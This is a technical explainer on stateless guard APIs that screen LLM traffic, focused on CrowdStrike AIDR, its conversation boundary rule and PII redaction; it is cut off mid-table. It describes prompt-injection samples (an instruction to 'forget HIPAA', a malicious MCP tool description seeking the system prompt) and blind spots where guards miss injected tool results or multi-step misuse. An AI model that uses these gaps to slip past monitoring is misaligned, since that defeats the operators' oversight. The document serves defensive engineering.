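# Screening LLM chat traffic one request at a time with a stateless guard API

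## What a guard API is, and where conversation history is kept

A guard API is a service that checks the text going into and out of a large language model and returns a decision on how the calling program should handle it. Companies use guard APIs to keep personal data from leaking, to enforce their own rules for a chatbot, and to catch prompt injection, which is text written to override the developer's instructions to the model. Many guards are stateless, meaning they keep no record of earlier messages or users between calls. A stateless guard is simple to run, but some misuse only shows up across several messages, and the guard can catch it only if the calling program sends enough of the conversation with each call.

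### The path of one message

Suppose an employee types a question into her company's HR assistant. Her browser sends the text to the application, the program behind the chat window. The application assembles a request for the model from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation so far and the new question. Before calling the model, it sends the same material to the guard in a single call, whose contents are called the payload. The guard runs its detectors on the payload, each of which checks for one kind of problem. It then compares the results with a policy the company has set and returns a verdict. If the verdict allows the request, the application calls the model, then calls the guard again with the model's answer included. The employee sees a reply only after this second call. CrowdStrike's *APIs*, the reference manual for its guard service AIDR, describes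 this sequence as the typical workflow.

Some deployments skip the first check. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, which documents a guard that Check Point sells as AI Guardrails, recommends a single call after the model has answered and before anyone sees the answer, because this adds the least delay. It describes the earlier check as optional, for companies that want to stop threats before the model processes them or that worry about data reaching an outside model provider. With only the later check, a card number in the user's question reaches the provider before the guard screens it.

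A gateway can call the guard API for every application behind it, so the applications don't have to. A gateway is a proxy that an organisation's calls to language models pass through. Cloudflare runs its checks in a gateway, first on the prompt and then on the model's response.

### What the guard can answer

The mildest verdict is a pass, followed by a report, where the guard logs a finding but lets the text through. A guard can also redact the text, which means it replaces the sensitive part with a mask, a typed token or a substitute value and returns the edited text. It can also block the text.

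Operators often use score thresholds to decide which requests to report and which to block. Traefik's *LLM Guard*, the manual for a gateway component, includes a sample configuration in which a prompt-injection model scores each request. The gateway blocks any request that scores above 0.7 and records any above 0.5 in the monitoring data. Aleph Alpha's *Guardrails* adds an option between reporting and blocking, called a label. The message still goes to the model, but with a notice naming the suspect categories, so that the model can decline or answer only the harmless part.

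A block from a guard API is usually only a recommendation. AIDR returns a field that reads "blocked: true", but in a custom integration the application has to act on it. Lakera also leaves the response to the application, and offers a Detect mode in which the main flag is always false, so that a company can see what the guard would have caught before using it to block requests. A gateway can enforce the block itself by refusing to forward the request, as Traefik's does with an HTTP 403 error.

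A detector sometimes crashes or times out and returns no verdict. A guard fails open if it then lets the traffic through, and fails closed if it blocks the traffic. Aleph Alpha's guard fails closed unless the operator chooses otherwise.

### What does the checking

The fastest detector is a pattern, which is a rule about characters. Aleph Alpha says a pattern check takes microseconds. Its sample policy looks for German tax numbers by matching any free-standing run of eleven digits. The weakness of this method is that an eleven-digit order number also matches.

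A small classifier is a model trained to make one judgement, such as whether a text is a prompt injection. It returns a score, and the operator picks the threshold. Traefik's examples use BERT-type language models, which label text instead of writing it.

The third kind is a language model that acts as judge. Llama Guard, which Meta trained for this work, labels a message "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories it found. Aleph Alpha says its version takes 0.5 to 2 seconds per check. A general-purpose model can also judge messages against a policy written in ordinary language; one of Aleph Alpha's examples tells the judge to reject anything unrelated to legal advice in Germany. This is more flexible but slower. In OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, a benchmark of judges that look for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, the median check took between 1.5 and 7.4 seconds, depending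 on the model. Aleph Alpha therefore suggests checking patterns first, so that messages blocked at that stage don't need the slower check.

### Who holds the conversation

Chat Completions, the older and still common interface, does not carry the conversation over from one request to the next. The application stores the transcript (all messages so far, in order) and resends it with every new question. In an example from OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, a user asks for the capital of France and then asks "And its population?" The second request contains the system prompt, the first question, the model's answer and the follow-up, because without the earlier messages the model could not tell what "its" refers to.

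A stateless guard keeps no memory between requests, but it can still check more than one message at a time, because the application's request to the model already contains the earlier conversation. At the twentieth question, for example, that request includes the previous nineteen exchanges, and the application can easily pass them all to the guard.

A guard may not analyse everything it receives. In Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations*, the guard raises detections only on the last interaction because earlier calls should already have covered the rest. Datadog evaluates the last message and uses the earlier ones as context. AIDR similarly analyses only the messages since the last assistant reply, or only that reply if it is the last message.

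Context can still change a verdict under such a rule. In one of Lakera's examples, a customer asks about the status of an order, and the model then prepares to export customer records to an outside email address. Lakera's detector for dangerous actions flags the call because nothing in the customer's question justifies the export. Without the question in the payload, the detector would have nothing to compare the export with, so Lakera requires callers to send the history if they want this check.

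OpenAI recommends its newer interface, the Responses API, for all new projects. With it, an application can leave the transcript with the provider. The second request in the France example then contains only the words "And its population?" and an identifier for the previous response, which the provider uses to look up the rest. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the provider saves response objects for 30 days by default, while conversation objects, another way to keep the thread, have no 30-day limit. The model still gets the full history, and OpenAI bills the customer for all the earlier input in the chain with each new request.

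When an application relies on a stored thread, a gateway on the customer's side receives only the newest input. Traefik's *Adapting AI Middlewares for Responses API* tells operators to point the guard at the request's "input" field, because the messages array it used to read is gone. With a stored thread, the guard therefore checks the newest input without the earlier conversation. A gateway can also fail to inspect text that it does receive. LiteLLM, another gateway, needed a patch in *v1.90.4* before several of its guards would inspect and redact text in the Responses format as they already did for Chat Completions.

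Customers don't have to store conversation history with the provider. An application can use the Responses API with storage switched off and resend the history itself, and a gateway's operator could require this. The gateway could also fetch the stored responses through the provider's API and rebuild the transcript before it calls the guard, but that takes extra work and an extra request, and someone first has to notice that the guard isn't receiving the history.

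### Four ranges of view

A guard can base its decision on anything from a single message to everything a person has ever typed. Four ranges matter in practice.

In the narrowest setup, the guard reads only one message. Some of Traefik's sample templates do this by selecting the first element of the messages array. When each request resends the whole transcript, that element is the oldest message, so a guard that used the sample unchanged would check the same message every time and miss all later ones.

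A wider check covers the latest turn, which is one user message and the model's reply, so a detector can assess the answer together with its question. Traefik has a setting, off by default, that adds the request's messages when the guard checks a response.

A guard can also check the full transcript. OpenAI's jailbreak judge comes close to this, reading up to ten turns unless the operator changes the limit, to catch requests that escalate gradually.

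The widest range is all of an account's conversations, including the one from last Tuesday and the one open in another browser tab.

A stateless verdict is a function of two things:

verdict = f(payload, policy)

A stateful monitor, a detector whose verdict also depends on a record it keeps of earlier messages, conversations or accounts, has a third:

verdict = f(payload, policy, stored state)

The first formula covers the first three ranges because one message, one turn or one transcript can fit inside a payload, provided the caller sends it and the detectors read it. It cannot cover the fourth because its only inputs are the request and the policy. If two accounts send the identical request under the identical policy, both get the same verdict, even if one has spent the month asking about recipes and the other has spent it collecting, piece by piece, the parts of something dangerous. This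 leaves aside random variation, which is enough of a concern in language-model judges that Traefik advises setting the randomness to zero for some of them.

A caller might try to get around this in two ways. The first is to name the user in the payload. AIDR accepts a user ID, and a policy can act on such fields, for instance by applying a special rule to interns. But an ID only identifies the user, and the guard has no record of their earlier requests to connect it to. The second is to include every past conversation in the payload. Somebody then has to store, select and send those conversations, which makes the system as a whole stateful even though the guard is still stateless. The payload would also soon reach a size limit, which for AIDR is one mebibyte per request, or about a million characters of plain English.

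Keeping a log does not make a guard stateful either. CrowdStrike records detections and metadata for later audit, and Lakera recommends sending user and session IDs so that investigators can find problem accounts afterwards. If an analyst reads those logs and writes a rule against one account, the analyst has added memory to the system by hand, and the guard's next verdict changes only because its policy changed.

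The terms "stateless" and "stateful" come from network security. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, a 2009 handbook from the US standards institute NIST, describes "stateless inspection firewalls", which don't track each flow of traffic and so cannot link several requests in one session. Stateful firewalls keep a table of connections and check each new packet against it, so they can block a packet marked as part of a connection that nobody opened.

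### How to read a detection score

Vendors and researchers use a few measures to describe detectors. A hypothetical day of traffic, in which 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, shows how these measures differ.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 297 of 9,900, or 3%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 of 387, or 23%. More than three in four alarms are therefore false, even though the recall and false positive rate look good.

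Precision is this low because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless messages produces more false alarms than correct detections. Benchmarks tend to hide this. OpenAI tested its jailbreak judges on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, and the default model reached 96.8% precision at 90% recall. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 3%, the same as in the table. With the same detector, precision falls from 97% to 23% when harmful messages make up 1% of the traffic instead of half.

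AUC sums up a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The same default model had an AUC of 0.928, but its recall at a false positive rate of 1% was zero. The judge probably gave its top confidence score to so many conversations, some of them harmless, that no threshold was strict enough to bring the false positive rate below 1%. The larger GPT-4.1 caught every attack at that rate but took about twice as long per check. These models are from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but any detector with coarse scores can have a good AUC and no usable threshold. For a guard that interrupts real users, recall at a low false positive rate is more useful than AUC.

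The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per conversation. Lakera, a guard vendor, says its customers at production scale typically see a rate below 0.5% once the guard has been tuned to their data. If the rate is 0.5% per check and errors are independent, a harmless conversation with twenty checks has about a one in ten chance of at least one false alarm. The errors probably aren't independent, since a topic that triggers a detector once is likely to trigger it again. In that case, the false alarms are concentrated in fewer conversations.

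## CrowdStrike AIDR: one guarded chat request, step by step

The security company CrowdStrike made AIDR (AI detection and response) generally available on 15 December 2025, according to its release note *AIDR general availability* (Lapine, 2025). Applications send their checks to the guard_chat_completions endpoint, which CrowdStrike describes as stateless.

CrowdStrike publishes sample requests and responses for this endpoint, so one chat can be followed through it. The samples show how the service should behave, but they come from vendor documentation, not independent tests. There is little evidence on how well the detectors work. LiteLLM's *CrowdStrike AIDR*, a setup guide for gateway operators, claims "over 99% efficacy" against prompt injection but gives no data and doesn't define efficacy. If it means recall, the false positive rate is still unknown. *Model updates* (Lapine, 2026) reports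 that the malicious-prompt detector became more accurate in March 2026, also without figures. That update applied automatically, so the same payload could get a different verdict the next day even if the policy hadn't changed.

### What the application sends

In CrowdStrike's main example, a user tells an HR chatbot that he is Jason Bourne and asks what information it has about him. The model calls a tool named hr-lookup, which fetches his record, and then writes a reply. Before showing the reply to the user, the application sends the conversation to AIDR.

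The conversation goes into a field named guard_input. Its messages array lists every message in order and labels each with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user, assistant for the model, and tool for tool output. An assistant message can hold a tool call instead of text, with the tool's name and arguments. AIDR treats any role it doesn't recognise as user.

A separate `tools` array describes the tools available to the model. The application can also add several candidate replies, if it hasn't yet picked one, or any other valid JSON, such as database records. AIDR analyses all of these.

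Outside guard_input, the application sets the event type to "input" for content going to the model or "output" for content coming back. It can also identify the user, the application, the model and the network address. In the HR example, the user ID belongs to Mary Potter, but the message names Jason Bourne as its sender. The only detector in the sample response checks for personal data, so it doesn't compare the two names.

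### How AIDR chooses its checks

The event type normally decides which policy applies. A company might, for example, block prompt injection on input and redact social security numbers on output. The default is input, so if an application submits a model's reply without setting the type, AIDR checks it under the input policy. One of CrowdStrike's samples does this. Its last message is the model's reply, but the response lists the input policy. If only the output policy called for redaction, the reply would go out unredacted.

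Each policy is a list of routes with conditions, and AIDR uses the first route that matches. If none matches, AIDR logs the event without analysing it, according to CrowdStrike's *Inspection Rules*.

Within the matching route, AIDR starts with access rules, which can allow, report or block a request based on the user, application, model or detector results. In an example from CrowdStrike's *Access Rules*, a contractor uses the HR chatbot. AIDR reports the contractor's access and any personal data in the reply, but blocks only when both occur together. The blocking rule refers to the two earlier matches through an attribute named rules.matched, which covers only rules that AIDR has already evaluated in the same call, not in earlier ones.

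An access rule can also end the evaluation early. "Allow and Stop" lets a request through without running the detectors. "Ignore and Stop" does the same but leaves no log entry, so an analyst who later investigates an exempted user will find no log of those requests.

If no access rule ends the evaluation, AIDR runs the detectors the operator has enabled. The detectors for personal data, secrets such as API keys, and customer-defined patterns read guard_input as structured data and can replace values in place, so the application gets back an object of the same shape.

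Other detectors, including those for malicious prompts, competitors' names and languages, only report what they find. They convert the fields to plain text and leave the original unchanged. The operator can still block a message because of a finding, but AIDR won't remove the offending part. This division makes sense because a message is usually still usable without its card number, while it is much harder to remove a manipulative instruction and be sure the rest is harmless.

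AIDR can also "defang" malicious web and network addresses by putting brackets around the dots, so that an analyst can still read the address but nobody can open it by accident. CrowdStrike's *Prompt Rules* gives 47[.]84[.]32[.]175 as an example.

### Checks on tool definitions

A model reads the description of a tool to decide when and how to use it, so a malicious description can steer the model before it calls the tool. AIDR has a separate detector for this, called MCP Validation. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

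The detector looks for hidden instructions in a tool's description. In CrowdStrike's sample, the description of a tool that supposedly returns definitions includes an instruction to pass the model's full system instructions as an extra parameter. The detector also flags two tools with the same name, since the model might call the wrong one. The sample has two tools named "lookup", one of which sends the user's question to an outside website. The detector also flags tools with different names but similar descriptions, because one may be impersonating the other. The operator sets how similar the descriptions must be.

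A stateless service can do all of this because the evidence is in one list. But if an application submits the tools from two servers in separate calls, AIDR can't detect that two of the tools share a name. It also can't detect that a tool's description has changed since yesterday, because it receives only today's version.

Some information can also get lost before it reaches AIDR. TrueFoundry's gateway sends the arguments and results of tool calls as plain text and doesn't put the tool's name in the field where AIDR expects it. Rules that block a particular tool therefore have no effect behind this gateway, although content checks still work.

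### What comes back

The application mainly needs four fields from the response.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| blocked | True if a rule or detector called for a block |
| transformed | True if AIDR edited the content |
| guard_output | The submitted content, with any edits in place |
| detectors | Each detector's findings, and which parts of the content it analysed |

The list of analysed parts numbers messages by their position in AIDR's log, which keeps only the analysed messages. In the HR example, "messages[0]" is therefore the final reply, not the system message, which has that index in the application's own array.

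A block can stop the remaining detectors from running, which saves time. CrowdStrike's *Application Collectors* gives an example in which a user tells a counselling chatbot to forget HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and show him his psychiatric records. The malicious-prompt detector blocks the request with a confidence of 1.0, and guard_output comes back empty. According to the summary line, AIDR did not run the detector for malicious addresses. But that detector's entry in the detectors field is "detected: false", the same as for a detector that ran and found nothing. A program that reads only this field would count the skipped check as a clean result.

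This makes no difference to the blocked message, which shouldn't go any further, but it does affect the statistics. If a message contains both a prompt injection and a social security number, the log may show only the injection, so a company that counts its data leaks from these logs would undercount them.

### The conversation boundary rule

AIDR doesn't analyse every message it receives in the messages array. The conversation boundary rule selects them by the role of the last message:

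- If the last message is from the assistant, AIDR analyses only that message.
- If the last message has any other role, AIDR analyses all messages since the previous assistant message.
- AIDR includes system messages in both cases.

The rule saves AIDR from rescanning the same messages with every call. It assumes that AIDR has already analysed all previous turns, as CrowdStrike states next to the endpoint's description.

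AIDR cannot check that assumption because it keeps no record of earlier calls. The next payload looks the same whether or not the application skipped a call. The rule is therefore safe only if the application submits every message at the right moment, which the developer must ensure.

It is less clear whether the earlier messages influence the verdict. CrowdStrike says they provide context and improve accuracy, but doesn't explain how. The sample log suggests they play little part, because its record of the content AIDR analysed contains the system message, the tool list and the final reply, but none of the turns in between. A company shouldn't count on AIDR to catch a request that is harmful only in light of something the user wrote ten messages earlier.

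Companies may be able to get around the rule, because it applies to the messages array and AIDR also analyses other fields in guard_input. An application could in principle copy old messages into another field so that AIDR scans them again, but AIDR would then process the same text with every call. CrowdStrike recommends the messages array for conversations, and none of its examples uses this workaround.

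### The HR example

The HR chat gives the application four occasions to call AIDR. In each case AIDR also includes the system message.

| When the application calls AIDR | Role of the last message | What AIDR analyses |
|---|---|---|
| After the user asks his question | user | The question |
| After the model decides to call hr-lookup | assistant | The arguments of the tool call |
| After hr-lookup returns the record | tool | The record |
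| After the model writes its reply | assistant | The reply |

CrowdStrike's sample contains only the call made after the reply. The record from hr-lookup includes an email address, a phone number and three social security numbers, and the model repeats all of them in its answer. Since the last message is from the assistant, AIDR analyses only the answer. It finds all five pieces of data and the name "Mr. Bourne".

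AIDR replaces the social security numbers and the email address with typed tokens such as <US_SSN>. It replaces the phone number with an encrypted one in the same format, which the application can later decrypt, and reports the name without changing it. AIDR's response contains "blocked: false" and "transformed: true". If the application shows the edited reply, the user doesn't see the original numbers, but he still sees the statement that he is a former CIA operative, because the detector didn't flag it.

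The tool result is still in guard_output, with every number intact. AIDR didn't analyse it, so the response doesn't report the personal data in it. If the company has chosen to log prompt text, the log also keeps the tool result unchanged. A company that uses redaction to keep social security numbers out of its systems could therefore store them in its security log, in a field meant for the redacted text.

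The call made after hr-lookup returned the record would have caught this. The last message at that point is the tool result, so AIDR would have analysed it, and an input policy that redacts personal data would have replaced the numbers before the model received them. The model then could not have repeated them, which is a drawback if the user has a legitimate reason to ask for his own number.

If the application never made that call, the numbers have already reached the model's provider by the time AIDR checks the reply. Later calls don't catch them either. The application resends the tool result with every new question, but AIDR skips it because it comes before the last assistant message. AIDR would miss a prompt injection hidden in a tool result in the same way. It could still catch the consequences, such as a password leaked in the model's reply, but it would not examine the instruction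 that caused the leak.

This mistake is less likely with a gateway than when a developer calls AIDR directly and has to remember each check. The application has to send a tool's result to the model in a new request, so a gateway that checks every request and response covers all four occasions in the table, provided it passes tool messages on to AIDR.

Making every call is still not enough if the application discards the edits. CrowdStrike's *Next-Gen SIEM*, a guide to searching the logs, gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot his social security number and asks about health insurance. The chatbot refers him to a colleague, and he signs off. AIDR analyses only the sign-off, where it redacts two names and an email address, so the social security number in his first message passes through unredacted.

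The example doesn't show why the number is still there. The application may never have submitted the first message, or the policy may not have covered it. Or AIDR may have redacted the number at the time, but the application kept the original in its transcript. An application that does this sends the original number to the model with the next question, so it needs to store the edited version.

CrowdStrike's samples don't always agree. The log entry for the HR chat lists three items of personal data, while the response lists six. The log entry also shows the name as redacted, but the response shows it as only reported. The two samples probably come from different runs or settings, so they are better evidence of AIDR's design than of what it reliably detects.

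### Who acts on the verdict

Enforcement of a block depends on the collector, CrowdStrike's term for the component that sends traffic to AIDR. An application that calls the endpoint directly has to enforce the block itself, but gateway collectors and those built into agent software do so automatically. Browser collectors can block or redact what an employee types, but CrowdStrike's *Policy Evaluation and Detections* notes that they can't change the answers users see. Logging collectors process events asynchronously and enforce nothing.

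Some settings leave the caller without a verdict. In Report Only Mode, which companies use to try out a policy, AIDR evaluates the rules and logs the findings but returns an empty result with the status "Success", so a program that looks for the blocked field won't find it. A company can also connect a collector without assigning a policy. According to Bifrost, another gateway, it then receives no decisions to enforce.

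The effect of an AIDR outage depends on the software in front of it. LiteLLM fails closed by default, returning an HTTP 500 error when it can't reach AIDR. Operators can make it fail open, but LiteLLM still enforces a block from AIDR even when it can't parse the rest of the response. It also fails the request if AIDR returns redacted text that it can't parse, because forwarding the original would undo the redaction.

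NVIDIA's *CrowdStrike AIDR integration*, part of its guardrail software, fails open and has a default timeout of 30 seconds. During an outage, it would let requests through unchecked, whereas a default LiteLLM installation would block them.

### Large payloads and delayed verdicts

The limit of one mebibyte per request applies to the whole payload, including old messages that AIDR won't analyse. A long session with bulky tool results could therefore reach the limit even when the new message is short. The application can drop older turns before it calls AIDR. Under the documented boundary rule, this doesn't change which messages AIDR analyses, as long as the application keeps the system messages and everything the rule would select. The application would have to split a single document that is over the limit, and AIDR would then judge each part without the others.

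Small requests seem to be quick. The timestamps in CrowdStrike's two sample logs are about 80 milliseconds apart, with one detector running on fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). These are only two examples, and a policy with more detectors may well take longer.

For large payloads, AIDR may return status code 202, which means it has accepted the request but hasn't finished the analysis. The application should then hold the message and repeatedly query the web address given in the response until the verdict arrives. A program that checks only for success would forward the message before the analysis is finished, because HTTP defines every code from 200 to 299 as a success.

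The sample response gives the pending request a lifetime of 5,760 minutes, or four days. AIDR therefore stores an unfinished job or its result between calls, but nothing in the documentation suggests that this stored data affects the verdict on any other request.

### Linked logs and separate verdicts

The payload can include identifiers that link several calls. CrowdStrike's *AIDR API Reference* lists a session identifier for correlating calls within one session and another field that groups related prompts and responses. It also lists a span identifier, which *API updates* (Lapine, 2026) introduced in March 2026 for correlating events in the logs. An application can give every call in a conversation the same span identifier.

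CrowdStrike describes these fields only as a way to correlate and group calls. The reference doesn't mention any effect on detection, and the endpoint's manual describes each request as independent. If two calls share a session identifier, AIDR doesn't look up the first before it evaluates the second.

One field in the reference does carry information over from an earlier call. When AIDR has replaced a value with an encrypted substitute, the application can send back the data needed to decrypt it, and AIDR restores the original before analysing the new text. The application has to store this data and include it in the payload, because AIDR doesn't store it.

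AIDR's logs can link a user's requests, but it judges each request separately. Suppose a contractor asks the HR chatbot on Monday who works in payroll, on Tuesday who approves changes to employees' bank details, and on Wednesday when that person is on holiday. On Thursday he asks for the form to change bank details. Any new employee might ask one of these questions, so AIDR may well pass all four, even though together they look like preparation for payroll fraud.

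An analyst who opens the logs on Friday can see all four questions together, but the chatbot has already answered them. CrowdStrike's *Logs & Findings* explains how to filter events by user and time, such as the last seven days, but somebody must have a reason to look at this contractor. CrowdStrike's example search also includes only events that triggered a detection, which would hide all four questions. If the company logs only metadata, the analyst can see that the contractor used the chatbot but not what he asked.

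The analyst can still prevent a fifth question by adding an access rule that blocks the contractor, but AIDR would then also reject his harmless questions.

Analysts can also mark a harmless prompt as benign if the malicious-prompt detector flags it. AIDR will then stop flagging prompts with a similar meaning anywhere in the company's account. The list of benign prompts holds up to 100 examples.

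CrowdStrike is adding more history to the product around the endpoint. On 1 September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced Falcon Guardian, which it calls the evolution of AIDR. For supported AI agents, the new product links prompts and tool calls to what then happened on the computer, and reconstructs whole sessions so that analysts can trace an incident. CrowdStrike also plans its own gateway, which was not yet in beta at the time of the announcement and was due for general release in the fourth quarter. The gateway is supposed to use information about the user, the device and the device's security status in policy decisions, so its verdicts would depend on more than the payload. However, a device's security status does not show what its user has asked before.

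## Redacting personal data when each call stands alone

A stateless guard can find and replace a social security number in a single message, because the number is sensitive no matter what the user wrote before. But a conversation usually mentions the same people more than once, and the model can only tell them apart if each person gets the same replacement every time. A stateless guard has no record of the replacements it used in earlier calls.

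### How a guard finds personal data

Pattern-matching rules work well for data with a fixed format. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a guard that combines such rules with a small model. It reports that the rules had an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 100% on email addresses, 95.5% on bank cards and 88% on Russian taxpayer numbers.

Adding a checksum test makes a pattern more precise. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others by a fixed formula, so a random string of digits has a one in ten chance of passing. German tax numbers also have a check digit, and testing it would rule out most of the eleven-digit order numbers that Aleph Alpha's sample pattern wrongly matches.

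The drawback is that a user who mistypes one digit of his card number has still disclosed the rest, and a strict checksum would let it through. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore leave checksums to a later step. Their detector, built at Cisco, flags anything that the text presents as a card number. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

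Names have no fixed format, so guards use named-entity models, which use the surrounding words to label text as a person, an address and so on. According to *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026), production systems often combine such models with pattern matching. Microsoft's open-source Presidio does this. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a model that labels eight categories of personal data and secrets. Its weights are freely available, and it is small enough to run on a laptop.

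These redaction models depend heavily on context. OpenAI tested its filter on short synthetic English texts, some with a clue such as "This is my home landline number" and some with only the value. Recall was 86% when the clue came before the value, 71% when it came after and 58% when there was no clue. For phone numbers, recall fell from 92% with a clue before the value to 32% without one.

In a chat, the context that shows a piece of text is personal data is often in a different message. For example, a chatbot asks for a phone number and the user types only the digits. AIDR would then check the digits without the question, under its conversation boundary rule.

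Sending more history helps only if the detector can use it. In another of OpenAI's tests, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number, and gives the number much later. The filter received the whole text, but its recall fell as the gap between the two grew. OpenAI suspects that the filter's training data contained too few cases like this.

A detector can also find a value and put it in the wrong category. In an example from LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking*, a manual for using Presidio in a gateway, Presidio replaces a zip code with `<US_DRIVER_LICENSE>`. Hsu and Berlin found a detector that labelled a French driving licence number as an IP address. This matters when the policy treats categories differently, for instance by blocking licence numbers but only logging IP addresses.

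### What the model can do with each replacement

If a user writes "Call me at 202-555-0155", the guard could replace the number in several ways, each leaving the model with different information.

| Method | What the model receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Call me at ************ | Tell that something is missing, and guess what from the sentence |
| Typed token | Call me at <PHONE_NUMBER> | Refer to the number in a reply, but not check its format or area code |
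| Format-preserving substitute | Call me at 202-555-0147 | Treat it like any phone number, for example by putting it in a form |

CrowdStrike also offers a partial mask, which leaves some characters visible. For example, showing the last four digits of a card number lets a customer recognise which card a chatbot's reply refers to. CrowdStrike can also replace the value with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from it, which AIDR's restoring endpoint cannot turn back into the original.

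A format-preserving substitute gives the model the most usable input, but nothing shows the model or the user that the value is fake. If the model passes a fake phone number to a tool that looks up customers by phone number, the tool will find nobody or the wrong person. A typed token would probably cause an obvious error instead.

CrowdStrike describes a similar problem with its browser collectors. For example, a user types the social security number 234-56-7890, the collector replaces it with 987-65-4321, and the model answers "Your SSN 987-65-4321 cannot be verified". The collector can't restore the original in the answer, so the user sees a number she never entered. CrowdStrike suggests using tokens or masks in browsers, because people can tell that these have replaced something.

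Format-preserving encryption is a poor fit for names because it would turn "Maria" into five other letters, while a realistic substitute has to be another name. According to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026), Presidio can insert hashes or numbered tokens but doesn't produce consistent, realistic substitutes.

### Restoring the original values

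AIDR can restore values it replaced using format-preserving encryption. This method uses a secret key and an extra input, called a tweak, to turn a value into another of the same length and format. AIDR returns the edited text with a field named fpe_context. The application keeps this field and later sends it with the text to a separate endpoint, which returns the text with the original values.

The field looks like gibberish, but it is base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. CrowdStrike's complete sample decodes to a short record containing:

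- the name of the encryption method, AES-FF1-256
- the type of the replaced value and its position in the message
- the substitute and the tweak
- what appears to be the identifier of a key

The record contains neither the original phone number nor the key. Someone who steals the record would still need access to CrowdStrike's service to recover the number.

This keeps the guard stateless. The application holds everything specific to the conversation, and CrowdStrike apparently holds only the key, which isn't tied to one conversation. Decryption requires the original tweak, so an application that loses a context may be unable to recover the values.

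A gateway can keep the context for the application. TrueFoundry's gateway keeps the context that AIDR returns after checking the user's message, and sends it back to AIDR with the model's answer. AIDR then restores the redacted values before it analyses the answer, so an output policy that redacts phone numbers would presumably redact a restored number again.

With LiteLLM and Presidio, the gateway itself stores the mapping between placeholders and the original data. In the manual's example, a user gives her name as Jane Doe, and the model receives "my name is [PERSON]". The model answers "Hey [PERSON], nice to meet you!" and the gateway restores the name before the user sees the reply. The application needs no changes, but the gateway must store the name until the reply arrives, so it is stateful for at least one exchange.

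The manual doesn't specify how long the gateway keeps the mapping. For identical tokens, the gateway may not need the mapping after it restores the reply. The application stores the restored reply, so its next request contains "Jane Doe" again, and the gateway can mask the name again. This protects the name only if the gateway checks the whole transcript each time. AIDR skips older messages, so an application that uses it needs two copies of the conversation, one with the real values for the user and one with the replacements for the model.

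### Two names over three turns

A manager asks an HR assistant about two applicants. The table shows what the model receives if the guard analyses only the newest message, as AIDR does, and the application stores the redacted version of each message.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maria Keller and Jonas Weber want to be team lead. | Jonas Weber ran our Leipzig office. | Write a rejection to Maria Keller. |
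| Identical tokens | <PERSON> and <PERSON> want to be team lead. | <PERSON> ran our Leipzig office. | Write a rejection to <PERSON>. |
| Numbered tokens, no mapping kept | <PERSON_1> and <PERSON_2> want to be team lead. | <PERSON_1> ran our Leipzig office. | Write a rejection to <PERSON_1>. |
| Numbered tokens, mapping kept | <PERSON_1> and <PERSON_2> want to be team lead. | <PERSON_2> ran our Leipzig office. | Write a rejection to <PERSON_1>. |
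| Deterministic substitutes | Elena Brandt and Paul Vogt want to be team lead. | Paul Vogt ran our Leipzig office. | Write a rejection to Elena Brandt. |

Identical tokens don't show the model which applicant ran the office or which one to reject. AIDR's tokens have this problem even within one message. In the HR example, three different social security numbers all became <US_SSN>. If the model's reply mentions both applicants, the tokens also don't show which name to restore where.

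Numbered tokens solve this within a message but can make it worse across messages. A stateless guard restarts its count with each call, so <PERSON_1> is Maria in the first turn, Jonas in the second and Maria again in the third. The model therefore receives a clear but false statement that the person being rejected ran the Leipzig office. Its letter may thank her for that work, and restoring the names would then give Maria credit for what Jonas did.

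The numbers stay correct if the application stores the mapping and sends it with each payload, or if the gateway keeps it for the session. They also stay correct without a stored mapping if the application submits the original transcript from the beginning every time and the guard redacts all of it, because Maria is then the first name in every call and always becomes <PERSON_1>. This takes more computing, and it fails if the application drops old turns to save space or if the detector misses Maria's name in one call and finds it in the next. AIDR's conversation boundary rule also prevents this approach for the messages array.

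Deterministic substitutes stay consistent without a mapping. The guard calculates each one from the original and a secret key, so the same name always gets the same substitute. If the list of substitute names is small, two people could get the same one. "Maria", "Ms Keller" and "Maria Keller" are also different strings, so a simple version of this method would turn one applicant into three people. Numbered tokens have the same problem unless the guard recognises that the names refer to the same person.

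By default, AIDR's format-preserving encryption uses a new random tweak for each request, so if Jonas's phone number appeared in the first and second turns, the model would receive two different numbers. Companies can instead set a fixed tweak, which CrowdStrike applies to the whole organisation.

With a fixed tweak, anyone who can read the redacted messages, such as the model's provider, can link them. If the same substitute phone number appears in January and in June, it belongs to the same person, even if different employees asked about him. Someone who knows a person's real number can also find its substitute if they can send the number through the guard and see the result. A separate tweak for each conversation would prevent most of this linking and still keep people distinguishable within one chat. The provider can link messages within a chat anyway, because it receives the transcript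 with every question.

### How often detectors get it wrong

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter reached 98% recall and 94% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic dataset in six languages. Both figures are for individual word fragments. On SPY, a synthetic collection of medical consultations and legal questions, it had 80% recall and 41% precision.

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter on 32 benchmarks and counted a detection as correct only if it covered exactly the right characters. Four of the results show how much performance depends on the text.

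| Dataset | Content | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
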